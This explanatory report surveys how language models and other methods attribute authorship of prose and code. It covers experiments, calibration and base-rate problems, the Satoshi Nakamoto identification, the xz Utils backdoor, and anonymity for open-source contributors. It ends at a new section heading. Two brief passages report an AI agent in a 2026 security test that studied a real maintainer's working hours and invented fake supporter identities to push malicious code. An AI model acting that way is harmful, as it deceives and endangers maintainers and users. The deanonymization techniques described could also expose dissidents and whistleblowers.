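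The researchers think that coding standards make experts harder to tell apart. They cite an earlier study by Kurtukova, Romanov and Shelupanov, in which a program identified inexperienced programmers 95% of the time, but experts who followed common standards less than half the time when the files were short. This can be consistent with the contest result, where stronger programmers were easier to identify. Contests reward ingenuity and nobody reviews the code, while professionals write code that colleagues need to read, so an expert may have a distinctive style but suppress it at work.

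### Language models as judges of code

All of these systems had to train on code by the candidates or by other programmers. A general-purpose language model can compare files without that training. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from 2024 and earlier, and two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, were good at it.

In the first test, authorship verification, a model had to judge whether the same person had written two contest solutions to different problems. When prompted to look at layout, vocabulary and syntax, GPT-4o recognized 79 of 100 pairs by the same person and 98 of 100 by different people. Gemini got 88 and 90 right. Some smaller models were useless, including a version of Meta's Llama 2 that answered "same" nearly every time.

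GPT-4o's 2% rate of false matches is low for a single pair of files, but comparing one file against those of 500 people would produce about ten false matches. The contest solutions are also old and public, so the models may have seen them in training.

In the second test, the model received an unsigned solution and one code sample from each of several candidates. In half the cases the real author wasn't among them, and the correct answer was "none". With ten candidates, Gemini was right about 80% of the time on C++ code and GPT-4o about 70%. Providing two or three samples per candidate didn't reliably help. On Java with ten candidates, GPT-4o named the right person in 98 of the 100 cases where that person was present, but it wrongly named somebody in 85 of the 100 cases where the author was absent.

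For larger pools, Choi and colleagues ran a tournament. The C++ files came from 500 people's GitHub projects, each with a single contributor, and were added between May and October 2024, after the models were trained. The model read the unsigned file with one file from each of 12 people and picked the most similar. The people it picked were then put into new groups of up to 12, so the pool shrank from 500 to 42, then to 4, then to 1. Unlike in Zhang and Zhang's tournament, a single mistake eliminated the right person for good.

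The table shows how often the real author was still in the running, from 300 test files in each language:

| | GPT-4o, C++ (500 people) | Gemini 1.5 Pro, C++ | GPT-4o, Java (686 people) | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 91% | 92% | 93% | 87% |
| After round 2 | 77% | 79% | 80% | 64% |
| After round 3 | 66% | 65% | 69% | 50% |

In the C++ tournament, GPT-4o rejected the real author 9% of the time in the first round, when it chose among 12 people, and about 15% of the time in the last round, when it chose among only four. The last round was harder because the three other candidates had already won two comparisons for resembling the unsigned file.

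Each search cost about $1.50. Picking the right programmer out of 500 people 65% of the time, with one sample from each, is impressive, since Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used eight samples per person and much easier material. But Choi and colleagues don't say whether the unsigned file and the sample came from different repositories. If they often came from the same one, the model could have matched the project's vocabulary, which would make the result less impressive.

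### Training a model on the candidates

Another way to use a language model is to fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples for one task. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, did this with seven models built for code, the largest with 7 billion weights. The models could name only people whose code was in their fine-tuning data, so this was a closed-set test. Here is the range of accuracy for the seven models, beside a neural network by Bogomolov and colleagues that learns from paths through the syntax tree:

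| Code | Programmers | Fine-tuned models | Syntax-tree network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, C++ | 20 | 94–100% | 90% |
| Contest, Java | 74 | 98–99% | 94% |
| Contest, Python | 66 | 91–98% | 71% |
| GitHub, C | 66 | 94–96% | 77% |
| GitHub, Java | 39 | 98–100% | 97% |
| LeetCode, six languages | 198 | 60–74% | 32% |

LeetCode is a website where people practice for programming interviews. Its problems have short solutions, and many people arrive at the same one. Dipongkor and colleagues give the example of checking whether a number is a power of two, which most people do with the same fast trick. If two people's solutions are almost identical, nothing in the code can show who wrote which.

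Accuracy on LeetCode also varied with the programming language, averaging 64% for C++, which made up 62% of the samples, and 94% for C#, which made up 2%. Dipongkor and colleagues think C++ solutions are more alike because so many people write them. A simpler explanation for part of the gap could be that few people used C#, so recognizing the language would leave a model with far fewer candidates. Only about 95 solutions were in C#, and each of the 198 programmers contributed at least ten solutions in total, so few can have used C# unless many used it only once or twice.

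### Style, or just length?

Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, found that models can rely on much cruder clues than an expert would. They studied code written by language models instead of people and tested whether a model could recognize its own, which matters to companies that use one model to check another's work.

Five models, including GPT-5 and smaller models from Anthropic, Google and others, solved 257 short Python problems. Each then had to pick its own solution from a pair that included one by another model. GPT-5 picked correctly 82% of the time against Grok 4 Fast, but its solution was the longer one in 97% of the pairs, so always choosing the longer solution would have been more accurate. DeepSeek-V3, which writes short solutions, picked its own only about 30% of the time. Across 14 such pairings, a model's accuracy closely tracked how often its own code was longer,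 with a correlation of 0.93.

Barkhordar and Thapa also showed the models one solution at a time, with nothing to compare it to, and asked whether they had written it. They ran this test on the same set of problems and two others. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on their own code and their accuracy on other code, was between 49% and 58%, where a coin flip would get 50%. GPT-5 never claimed a solution as its own, so ordinary accuracy would have made it look better than the models that claimed almost everything.

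They then removed comments and type labels from the code, gave variables neutral names, standardized the layout, and checked that the programs still worked. When they repeated twelve of the results on the cleaned code, ten dropped to about chance. The other two followed differences in length that the cleaning hadn't removed. A simple program trained on examples could still tell GPT-5's cleaned code from another model's 93% to 96% of the time, so the code still contained identifying information that the language models weren't using.

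The study is a limited guide to human programmers because its solutions averaged only 7 to 20 lines, and of the five main judges only GPT-5 was a company's leading model. Length and commenting can also be real habits. If one of ten candidates writes long, heavily commented files, a model that relies only on those features could still be right. But a clue that many people share will not distinguish 500 candidates, and the length of a programmer's files varies with the task. Studies that use language models to judge human code should therefore report how well a rule such as "pick the file closest in length" would have done on the same files.

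A detail of the prompt can affect accuracy just as much. Barkhordar and Thapa also gave models two solutions and the names of the two models that wrote them, and asked which solution was by a particular one. In an early version, the names appeared in the same order as the solutions, and most of the models being tested scored between 86% and 99% by following the order. After the names were shuffled, GPT-5.3-Codex correctly identified Claude Opus 4.6's solution only 8% of the time when the other was by a small Gemini model. It could tell the two styles apart but usually swapped the names, perhaps because it expected Claude's code to be better documented.

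### One unsigned file and no samples

None of these experiments tests whether a model can recognize a programmer from memory, as Desai and colleagues did with prose. A limited search found no 2026 study that asked a model to name the person who wrote a single unsigned source file. The recent work on recognizing authors without samples, like that of Barkhordar and Thapa, concerns code written by language models. So does some of the newest work with trained systems. *Code Fingerprints* (2026), for example, trains a system to tell which of four models wrote a program.

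The results for prose don't necessarily apply to code. Reddit shows a username beside every comment, but a source file may name a company, a list of contributors, or no one. The project's version history records who wrote each line, but AI companies don't disclose how much of that history they train on. A model could have been trained on thousands of someone's functions without the person's name beside them.

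Files in shared projects also have no single author. When a programmer has a chatbot write the code, the style is mostly the chatbot's. AI-written journal reviews were much harder to attribute than human ones, probably for the same reason.

Other clues could make code easier to attribute than prose. Comments are ordinary writing, and a file can contain a project's name or solve a problem that very few people work on. A model that knows the project might name its founder. If the founder wrote the file, that answer would be correct, but it would be more like guessing who wrote a paper from its abstract than recognizing a programmer's style.

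A proper test would need files that the models could not have seen in training, each written by one person, with names and copyright notices removed. Researchers would have to ask a model who wrote each file, first from the code and then from only a description of what the code does, and compare the two scores. They would also have to include both famous programmers and those with little public code, because models recognized prolific Reddit users far more often than occasional ones.

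## How far can a named author be trusted?

Someone who gets a name from a model usually has no answer key, so it matters whether the model can tell a good answer from a guess. Desai and colleagues asked for a confidence level with every name. This is how the levels compared with the results on their four public sets of texts (stories, papers, journal reviews and Reddit comments):

| Model | Right, all answers | Average confidence | Answers at 25% confidence or more | Right, among those | Wrong at 80% confidence or more, as a share of all answers |
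|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 27% | 17% | 25% | 87% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 17% | 15% | 18% | 76% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15% | 22% | 27% | 53% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 11% | 14% | 16% | 52% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% | 43% | 72% | 7% | 5.1% |

Fable 5.2 is underconfident. The answers it gives with at least 25% confidence are right 87% of the time. They make up a quarter of its answers and contain about four fifths of its correct names, while the rest are right only about 7% of the time. It named the *Nature Sustainability* reviewer correctly with 27% confidence. But the 87% is an average, so answers near 25% confidence are probably less reliable.

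Fable 5.2 made around nine confident mistakes in 3,100 answers. DeepSeek made about 160, and its confidence is close to useless. An investigator might run DeepSeek on a private computer to keep a leaked document away from AI companies, but it is the least trustworthy of the five models.

The wording of the question matters too. Desai and colleagues tested Fable 5.2 on 500 journal reviews and 500 Reddit comments, chosen to include many writers it knew well. They asked about each text twice, once with little more than "Who wrote this text?" and once with their usual prompt, which requires a best guess.

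| Texts | Prompt | Names given | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal reviews | Short question | 294 | 128 (44%) |
| Journal reviews | Usual prompt | 442 | 134 (30%) |
| Reddit comments | Short question | 296 | 157 (53%) |
| Reddit comments | Usual prompt | 480 | 181 (38%) |

The usual prompt produced 332 more names but only 30 more correct ones. It suits researchers, who want to know everything a model can do, but it's a bad way to find out who wrote something.

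### Asking five times

Desai and colleagues also ran Fable 5.2 five times on the same Reddit comments. Its overall accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%, but it gave the same answer every time for only 404 of the 1,240 comments, about a third. The model was right in all five runs for 310 comments, wrong in all five for 784, and right in some runs for the other 146. When an answer changed, it usually went from one wrong name to another.

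Repeating the question is an easy way to spot a guess. Of the 404 answers that stayed the same all five times, 310 were right (77%), compared with about 30% overall. The other 94 were wrong every time, so repeating the question would not reveal those errors.

### When there is nobody to find

All these percentages depend on whose texts went into the test. Lermen and colleagues give a formula that shows how much this matters when a system matches anonymous accounts to a candidate pool:

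precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match in the pool. TPR, the true positive rate, is the same as recall. FMR, the false match rate, is the share of targets with a match for whom the system names the wrong person. FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of targets without a match for whom it names anyone. The numerator counts correct names and the denominator counts all names given.

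Suppose a system finds 50% of the people who have a match, names the wrong person for 5% of them, and gives a name for 2% of the people who have none. These rates are invented for the example. With 10,000 anonymous accounts, the results would be:

| | Half have a match | One in a hundred has a match |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with a match | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct names | 2,500 | 50 |
| Wrong names, accounts with a match | 250 | 5 |
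| Wrong names, accounts without a match | 100 | 198 |
| Precision | 2,500 / 2,850 = 88% | 50 / 253 = 20% |

The system performs equally well in both columns. In the second, 9,900 cases have no right answer, so even a 2% error rate produces 198 false names, compared with 50 correct ones.

The invented rates are fairly close to real ones. Lermen and colleagues' web-browsing agent named 67% of its Hacker News targets correctly and 7% wrongly. But all 338 targets had an identity to find, so the test could not measure the third rate.

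The test that split Reddit accounts by date included 5,000 accounts with no match. From this, the researchers estimated that the system, without its final ranking stage, could find about 9% of the matchable people at 90% precision when only one account in 10,000 had a match. This looks too optimistic. To reach that precision, the system could name someone for at most one in a million accounts without a match, and a sample of 5,000 is too small to establish a rate that low. If the true rate were one in 5,000, a sample of that size would have more than a one-in-three chance of containing no false matches, but precision would be only about 4%.

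An employer who knows that one of 40 staff members wrote a memo is in the situation shown in the first column, or a better one. Someone searching a forum for employees is more likely to be in the situation shown in the second.

### Who gets the blame

A model working from memory can only name people it has learned about, unless it makes up a name. Its wrong guesses should therefore tend to be people who have published a lot, especially in the real author's field. Piper, for example, was wrongly named as the author of her friends' writing. This tendency is an inference, since the accuracy figures for human authors don't show who was wrongly named.

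Desai and colleagues measured something similar for AI-written texts. They asked Fable 5.2 which company's model had written each of 2,542 texts by 34 models. It recognised nearly every text from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But it was right only 51% of the time when it named Anthropic and 39% when it named OpenAI, because it also attributed many texts by lesser-known rivals to those two companies. When it named one of the eight smaller companies, it was right 79% of the time. Some of the rivals had reportedly trained their models on the big companies' output, so part of the confusion may reflect real resemblance. Texts by a famous writer's imitators could be misattributed to that writer in the same way.

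The name a model gives can vary with an author's race and gender as well as fame. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models who had said or written thousands of quotations. Accuracy rose with the author's fame, measured by the number of Google results for the name. When the researchers compared authors of different races and genders who were about equally famous, the models still credited White authors more often than others, and White men most often.

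Attributing quotations tests a model's memory for particular passages more than its ability to recognize style. If models also identify Black and female authors less accurately in new writing, those authors would get less credit for their signed work and be slightly harder to identify when they write anonymously. Models that produce White men's names more readily might also wrongly attribute other people's texts to White men, but Berman and colleagues' accuracy figures don't show whether this happens.

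An accusation can do harm even if it doesn't hold up. In May 2026 the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced claims that AI had written the winning story. Desai and colleagues recount that the magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, investigated by asking Claude, and that many people mocked it for this. The author was cleared of misconduct. That dispute was about whether a person had written the story at all, but someone who wants to know which person wrote an anonymous complaint could also just ask a model.

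### Clues from outside the text

If account details reach the model, like the email address that Claude Code quoted, it can name the right author without relying on the writing. Most people who try this paste in their own work, so such a leak looks like a success. If they pasted in a colleague's work, the same leak would push the model towards their own name instead of the colleague's. Testing texts by several people from one account would therefore help to expose the leak.

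To save money, Desai and colleagues used Claude Code for a few of their tests, including the comparison of reasoning effort on Reddit. The account holder hadn't written the Reddit comments, so a leak of the account holder's identity could hardly have produced a correct username.

The conversation can also give the model clues. A manager who complains to a chatbot about a difficult employee and then asks who wrote an anonymous letter has already suggested a suspect.

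### What a court would want

Courts were debating stylistic evidence long before chatbots existed. In United States federal courts, a judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert, using criteria from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. These include whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal judge in New Jersey let an FBI specialist point out similarities between the defendant's writing and the disputed texts, but did not let him tell the jury who wrote them.

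Stylistic evidence can be more useful early in a case. In 1996 the FBI compared the Unabomber's manifesto with letters by Theodore Kaczynski that his family had handed over. The comparison helped agents get a warrant to search his cabin, where they found bomb parts and a copy of the manifesto. A warrant requires only probable cause, and a mistaken search, though unpleasant, can still clear the person. The proof beyond reasonable doubt needed to convict Kaczynski would have come mostly from the cabin.

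Many forensic scientists, including linguists, prefer to report a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the suspect wrote the text than if someone else did. Mosteller and Wallace's odds worked this way. In the invented example above, a correct hit on an account with a match is 25 times as likely as a false hit on one without. An expert can testify to that ratio, but the court judges from the other evidence whether the odds before the comparison were even or 1 to 99.

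When a language model names an author and gives a confidence level, its answer mixes the two. An expert who relied on that answer would also need an error rate for texts like the one in dispute, and would have to explain why the model might give a different answer on the next run.

### The hunt for Satoshi Nakamoto

The inventor of the digital currency bitcoin used the name Satoshi Nakamoto and stopped posting in 2011. On April 8, 2026, *The New York Times* named Adam Back, a British cryptographer, as the person behind it. *My quest to solve bitcoin's great mystery* (Carreyrou and Freedman, 2026) describes how John Carreyrou listed more than a hundred words and phrases that stood out in Satoshi's writing and searched for them in the X accounts of about a dozen people often suspected of being Satoshi. Back had used nearly all of them. Carreyrou then found that Back had outlined most of bitcoin's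 design on a mailing list a decade before bitcoin appeared.

The style evidence included hyphenation errors. According to Brave New Coin, Back shared 67 of Satoshi's 325 distinct errors, and the next suspect shared 38. That is a real gap, but a suspect who left more writing had more chances to match, and Back had posted a great deal. The suspects had also spent years on the same mailing lists, discussing the same problems in the same jargon.

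The *Times* also asked the computational linguist Florian Cafiero, who had once failed to identify Satoshi, to try again with function words. Of 12 suspects, Back came out closest to Satoshi's founding paper, but Cafiero called the result inconclusive. Like Delta, this comparison always ranks some suspect first, even if none of them is the author. Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter hostile to the article, reports that the gap between Back and another candidate was "barely distinguishable" and that others moved ahead when Cafiero changed his method.

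Carreyrou went further than Cafiero, telling NPR (2026), "Now we know it's Adam Back." Back denied it on X, writing "I'm not satoshi." He attributed the rest to coincidence and "similar phrases from people with similar experience and interests" (Quartz, 2026). That is a good explanation for the vocabulary matches, but a less obvious one for the hyphens.

The crypto editor of Fortune (2026) thought the *Times* had probably got it wrong through confirmation bias. The article's handling of one piece of contrary evidence supports this. Back had produced emails from 2008 in which Satoshi wrote to him to check a citation, but Carreyrou came to suspect that Back had sent them to himself. If evidence of innocence can be treated as a cover story, very little could clear a suspect. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Is “Satoshi Nakamoto” Really Adam Back?*, found the article convincing,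 "but it's written to be convincing", and offered no opinion on who Satoshi is.

Earlier attempts to identify Satoshi are also a reason for caution. Carreyrou and Freedman counted more than 100 proposed names, and unless Satoshi was a group, at most one of them was right. Huxiu's *无人知晓真面目的比特币创始人* (2026), a Chinese article about Satoshi's identity, notes that studies of Satoshi's style have reached contradictory answers. Some gave a high rank to Craig Wright, an Australian who claimed to be Satoshi. The High Court in London ruled in 2024 that he was not.

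Satoshi could settle the matter by signing a message with an early bitcoin key or moving some of the coins, but a person wrongly named as Satoshi has no comparable way to disprove it. Peter Todd, whom an HBO documentary named as Satoshi in 2024, could at least show photographs of himself skiing and caving at times when Satoshi was posting. Adam Back would need similar evidence from more than 15 years ago, and in the meantime some people will believe that he controls about 1.1 million bitcoins, worth $118 billion in the spring of 2025.

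## What does this mean for open-source contributors and software security?

Satoshi Nakamoto was an open-source programmer, someone who publishes code that anyone can read, use and change. Most open-source programmers use their own names, partly because a public record of good work helps them find jobs. Those who don't are often working on something that could get them into trouble.

### Why programmers hide their names

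In August 2015, a Chinese developer known as clowwindy wrote on GitHub that the police had visited. They wanted clowwindy to stop working on Shadowsocks, a tool for getting around China's internet censorship, and then to delete the code. The developer complied but did not say how the police had found out who was behind the username.

Democracies prosecute developers too. Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency "mixer", software that pools many people's deposits so that outsiders can't easily follow the money. The US Department of Justice indicted two of its developers, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, in 2023, according to *U.S. v. Storm* (2026) by the DeFi Education Fund, which advocates for decentralized finance. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money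 and evade sanctions. Storm has asked the judge for an acquittal. His retrial is scheduled for April 26, 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

Storm worked under his own name, so nobody had to identify him. But the law firm Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) advises developers of mixers to ask a lawyer whether they need a license. Some of these developers may prefer to work under a pseudonym.

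Software can also bring its author unwanted attention from strangers. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data transfer program built into a huge number of products, many of which include his name in their license notices. In 2021 he published a death threat he had received from a man who apparently blamed him for a hacking attack.

Other contributors have more ordinary reasons not to use their legal names. Some employers claim rights to code that their staff write at home, or forbid outside projects altogether. Some contributors, including many transgender people, go by a name that doesn't match their identity documents.

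### What a public repository gives away

Most open-source projects use Git, a program that keeps a record of every change. Each recorded change is called a commit, and its entry looks something like this invented one:

```
Author: R. Developer <rdev@example.org>
Date:   Tue Mar 5 23:41:07 2024 +0800

    Fix crash when the input file is empty
```

The "+0800" means that the programmer's computer was set to a time zone, such as China's, that is eight hours ahead of UTC, the international reference time. Git copies the name, email address and time zone from the programmer's settings without checking them, so anyone can make them up or enter someone else's. *Who's Pushing the Code?* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes impersonation on GitHub as a serious concern that has already led to attacks.

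Working hours are harder to fake for years. In July 2026, an AI agent taking a security test targeted the maintainer of a real project and read the commit history to estimate when that person would be online, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

Git also keeps old versions of files, so deleting a file from a project doesn't remove it from the history. Hackers also leave sensitive information in their commit histories. The Hacker News' *GitHub Commit History Exposes 80,409 Espionage Commands From Chinese-Speaking Hackers* (2026) describes a commit history that covered two years of spying on victims in 23 countries.

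Besides code, contributors usually write a good deal of English in commit messages, bug reports, code reviews and mailing lists. Mailing-list archives can last for decades. The *Times* search for Satoshi used 134,308 posts from three lists that were active between 1992 and 2008, according to Unchained's *NYT Names Adam Back as Satoshi Nakamoto*.

The files that someone works on are another clue. Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying unique developers in OSS projects*, plan to have language models decide which names and email addresses in the history of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, belong to the same person. They want cleaner data for studying how developers work together, and they have not published results yet. They also plan to test whether it helps to know which files each identity changed, using a measure called cosine similarity:

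similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are lists of how often two identities changed each file, a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. Suppose one identity changed three files 10, 5 and 0 times, and another changed them 4, 2 and 0 times. Their similarity is 1, the maximum, because they divided their work in the same proportions. A third identity that changed them 0, 1 and 9 times has a similarity of about 0.05 to the first.

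The kernel has about 15,000 contributors, which makes more than 112 million possible pairs. If that is too many for the models, Su and colleagues will first discard pairs whose names and addresses look nothing alike. This would keep pairs that exist because someone mistyped their own address, but it would discard most deliberate pseudonyms. Someone trying to unmask a contributor would do better to start by comparing which files contributors changed, although the files of two colleagues working on the same part of the kernel would also overlap.

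### The prose around the code

The English that contributors write around their code probably threatens their anonymity more than the code itself does. Programs that identify authors from their code do best on contest entries and much worse on professional work, and nobody has shown that a model can name a programmer from memory. Style guides and code review also suppress personal style in shared projects.

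AI tools are diluting personal style further. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages (2026)* looked at 5,682 GitHub projects behind some of the most widely used software packages. The share of commits with declared AI involvement rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. The real share is higher, because many people don't declare their AI use.

Style guides rarely cover how contributors argue in bug reports, so their writing may still identify them. Claude Fable 5.2 could name the writers of most comments from a C++ forum, and discussions on GitHub are similar in subject and tone. Bug reports may also mention the writer's hardware, the unusual system their employer runs, or a conference where they met another developer. Lermen and colleagues used such facts to match Hacker News accounts to names, and they conclude that "practical obscurity" no longer protects people who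 post under pseudonyms.

Nobody seems to have run such a test on GitHub comments or commit messages, and a search in late 2026 found no recorded case of a language model unmasking an open-source contributor. The closest is Vitalik Buterin's challenge, but he invited the attempt, and the disguised text was a post rather than code. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because the models that recognize writers best are a few months old, and a police force or company that identified someone this way would have little reason to announce it.

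### Jia Tan

Attribution could also protect software. In a well-known attack on an open-source project, a contributor called Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining control of xz Utils, a set of compression tools that nearly every Linux system includes. Lasse Collin had maintained the project largely alone, as an unpaid hobby.

Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, divide the attack into stages. Jia Tan began sending small, useful fixes in late 2021. In 2022 several accounts complained on the mailing list about the project's slow progress and pressed Collin to accept help. The accounts seemed to have no other purpose. According to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), Collin replied that Jia Tan would have a bigger role, and by December 2022 Jia Tan was merging changes alone.

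In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that ran it, concealed in files that looked like test data. The backdoor targeted SSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. A month later Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long and found the backdoor before the new version had reached most systems.

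Reading Jia Tan's earlier code more closely might not have helped. According to *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), only eight commits contained malicious code, and most of the rest looked like normal development.

The attack set off a search for the person behind the name Jia Tan. In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, the Linux developer Alejandro Colomar (2024) counted the time zones in Jia Tan's commits and found 676 at +0800, 10 at +0300 and 4 at +0200. Two days later Colomar corrected part of the analysis, because the recent +0200 dates seemed to come from Jia Tan reapplying commits by Collin, who lives in Finland. At least some of the 14 exceptions were therefore probably not slips that revealed a home in eastern Europe or the Middle East.

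Jacob Bachmeyer looked only at when the commits were made, ignoring their stated time zones. In a message archived by Openwall (2024), a security project, he reported that about 85% fell within the five hours after noon UTC. That is 8 p.m. to 1 a.m. in China, which would suit someone with a day job, and 3 p.m. to 8 p.m. in Moscow, which wouldn't suit an ordinary office worker particularly well. Bachmeyer said the pattern was probably a weak indicator.

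Welsh and colleagues measured the mood, punctuation, readability, vocabulary and average sentence length of the issues Jia Tan had opened on GitHub. They then sorted the texts with k-means, an algorithm that divides items into a chosen number of groups so that the members of each group are as close as possible to the group's average. The texts separated best into two groups. One was mostly cheerful and appeared mainly in early 2023. The other contained most of the negative texts and was more common from the middle of that year. The first group returned around the time the backdoor was added. The researchers suggest that two people might have shared the account.

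This is weak evidence. K-means produces two groups whenever someone asks for two, even if a single person wrote everything, and the usual ways of comparing different numbers of groups can't show that one group would be better. The mood of the texts was among the measurements, so the grouping itself partly produces the difference in mood. One person can also be friendly while earning trust and curt later. Welsh and colleagues don't report running the same test on Collin's writing, which would have shown how often it splits a single author in two.

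Even if there were two writers, the analysis wouldn't identify them, and investigators had no suspects to compare them with. The accounts that pressed Collin posted so little that comparing their style with Jia Tan's would also have been difficult. In The Intercept (2024), a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said there was no indication yet whether a government, a hacking group or a rogue developer was responsible. Mastronardi (2026) says in *Half a Second*, a book about the attack, that nobody has identified the operator.

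### Looking for the next one

A project doesn't need to know who a contributor is to notice suspicious behavior. Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, searched xz and 19 similar projects for people who had behaved like Jia Tan. Of 1,996 people who had proposed changes, 40 had merged one of their own without review. Nealon then looked for those who had done so within two years of joining, and removed people who had been involved for more than four years and a few odd cases. Four remained:

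| Contributor | Time before first unreviewed merge | Unreviewed merges | What Nealon found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 months | 43 | Took over the project after meeting the previous maintainer in person |
| B | 7 months | 7 | Had contributed for years under an older email address |
| Jia Tan | 10 months | 24 | Planted the backdoor |
| C | 20 months | 3 | Had an email address at the same company as the maintainer |

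A list of four is short enough to check by hand, but Nealon set the search limits knowing that Jia Tan should appear on the list, so the search might do worse on a new attacker. Contributor A also looks more suspicious than Jia Tan on both measures in the table. Nealon cleared the other three using an employer's website, company email addresses and a meeting in person. An honest contributor hiding from a government could not have offered any of these.

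Other warning signs have the same problem. Welsh and colleagues note that "Hans Jansen", who supplied code that the backdoor later relied on, left no trace elsewhere on the internet, but the same is true of a careful dissident.

Simple technical checks also flag innocent people. defected's *The XZ Utils backdoor* demonstrates a tool that flags contributors whose time zone changes more than a set number of times. The tool flagged Jia Tan for 14 changes and Collin for 36. Most of Collin's were probably due to Finland changing its clocks twice a year.

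Style could be more useful for noticing that someone else has taken over a trusted account. A project could compare new code with the account's older work to check whether the same person wrote both. But when Choi and colleagues tested GPT-4o, it failed to recognize about a fifth of the pairs of code samples by the same programmer. At that rate, a project that received 100 genuine commits a month would get about 20 false alarms. Newer models may do better, and combining several commits would help, just as combining fragments helps identify programmers. Even then, a programmer who starts using an AI assistant might look like an intruder.

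Fake supporters are also getting easier to create. In the July 2026 test described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, the AI agent invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept malicious code, but a person rejected it. A single model can write in many styles, so a difference in style is no longer good evidence that two accounts belong to different people.

### Tracing malware

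Investigators would also like to link malware to its authors, and Choi and colleagues list this among the main uses of their method. It is harder than most of the tasks in the experiments because malware usually arrives compiled, often has several authors, and may include code they copied or bought. Those authors may never have published anything under their real names.

Attackers also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained a forged technical marker that pointed to a North Korean group, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Attackers can imitate another programmer's habits too.

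### Known to whom?

Copyright is the reason people cite most often for projects wanting to know who contributes, as *On "real name" policies* (DeVault, 2023) explains. Contributors to the Linux kernel add a "Signed-off-by" line to each change, which certifies, among other things, that they have the right to submit the code. If a company later claims that it owns the code, the project needs someone to ask.

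From 2006 the Linux kernel's instructions told contributors to sign "using your real name (sorry, no pseudonyms or anonymous contributions.)" In 2018, someone on a mailing list for developers of Gentoo, another Linux-based system, traced the rule to its origin and could find no legal analysis behind it. The kernel's developers did not always enforce the rule. In a comment under *Eudyptula Challenge Status report* (2017) on the Linux news site LWN, the site's editor said that one contributor was using a pseudonym, but that the people who accepted the patches knew who it was.

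In February 2023 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, changed the wording in the kernel's instructions to "using a known identity (sorry, no anonymous contributions.)" Torvalds (2023), in *Documentation*, wrote that the kernel had always accepted nicknames and that he didn't want to scare away people who go by a name they prefer. Another page of the instructions still banned pseudonyms until Askar (2025), in *docs*, corrected it two years later.

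The change also left open what "known" means. Soon afterward, a reviewer in a *staging* thread on the Linux kernel mailing list wondered how he was supposed to "know" a newcomer's pseudonym. Developers of OpenWrt, an operating system for internet routers, argued about the same point in 2024. Štetiar (2024), in *here we are again*, cited a Linux Foundation clarification that a contributor's name only has to identify them within the community. In the same thread, Paul D (2024) quoted a critic who asked, "Known to whom, and to what degree?"

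The guidance quoted in recaptime.dev's *Linux DCO* defines a real name as whatever name the community knows someone by, as long as the project can contact them if a problem comes up. A patch by brian m. carlson, in *SubmittingPatches*, proposed a similar rule for Git. The rule still excluded anonymous contributions, and a reply on the Git mailing list suggested stating this more firmly, because nobody can trace where an anonymous contributor's code came from.

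This seems a sensible compromise for copyright, but it does little to stop an attacker. Jia Tan would have satisfied even the old rule, because the name looked ordinary and nobody checked it. Passport checks would keep out dissidents but probably not a government agency, which can supply false papers. Requiring a second person to approve every change is a better defense because it doesn't depend on who the contributor is, though many small projects have only one active maintainer.

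Keeping a known pseudonym has also become riskier since 2023. To earn trust under one name, a contributor has to keep using it, and every comment adds to the writing that someone could match with their other accounts. A contributor worried about this could start a new account for each project, but would then look like Hans Jansen.

### Reporting a flaw without a name

Maintainers have much less reason to demand a name from someone reporting a security flaw, because they can test whether the flaw exists regardless of who found it. People who report flaws also have reason to be afraid. In January 2024 a German court fined a programmer €3,000 after he found a password in a company's software, used it to look at a customer database, and reported the problem. A 2020 directive from the US government's cybersecurity agency forbids federal agencies to require personal information from people who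 report flaws in their systems.

Leaving a name off a security report may no longer keep the writer anonymous. A good report explains in detail how the writer found the flaw and why it matters, which makes it a long sample of their prose and their way of thinking. Few people may work on that kind of flaw, which narrows the list of possible writers. A company embarrassed by a report could ask a model who wrote it, and even a wrong answer could cause trouble for the person named. Projects can reduce the risk by publishing their own description of the flaw and keeping the original report private.

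## What does this mean for whistleblowers, peer reviewers and other anonymous writers?

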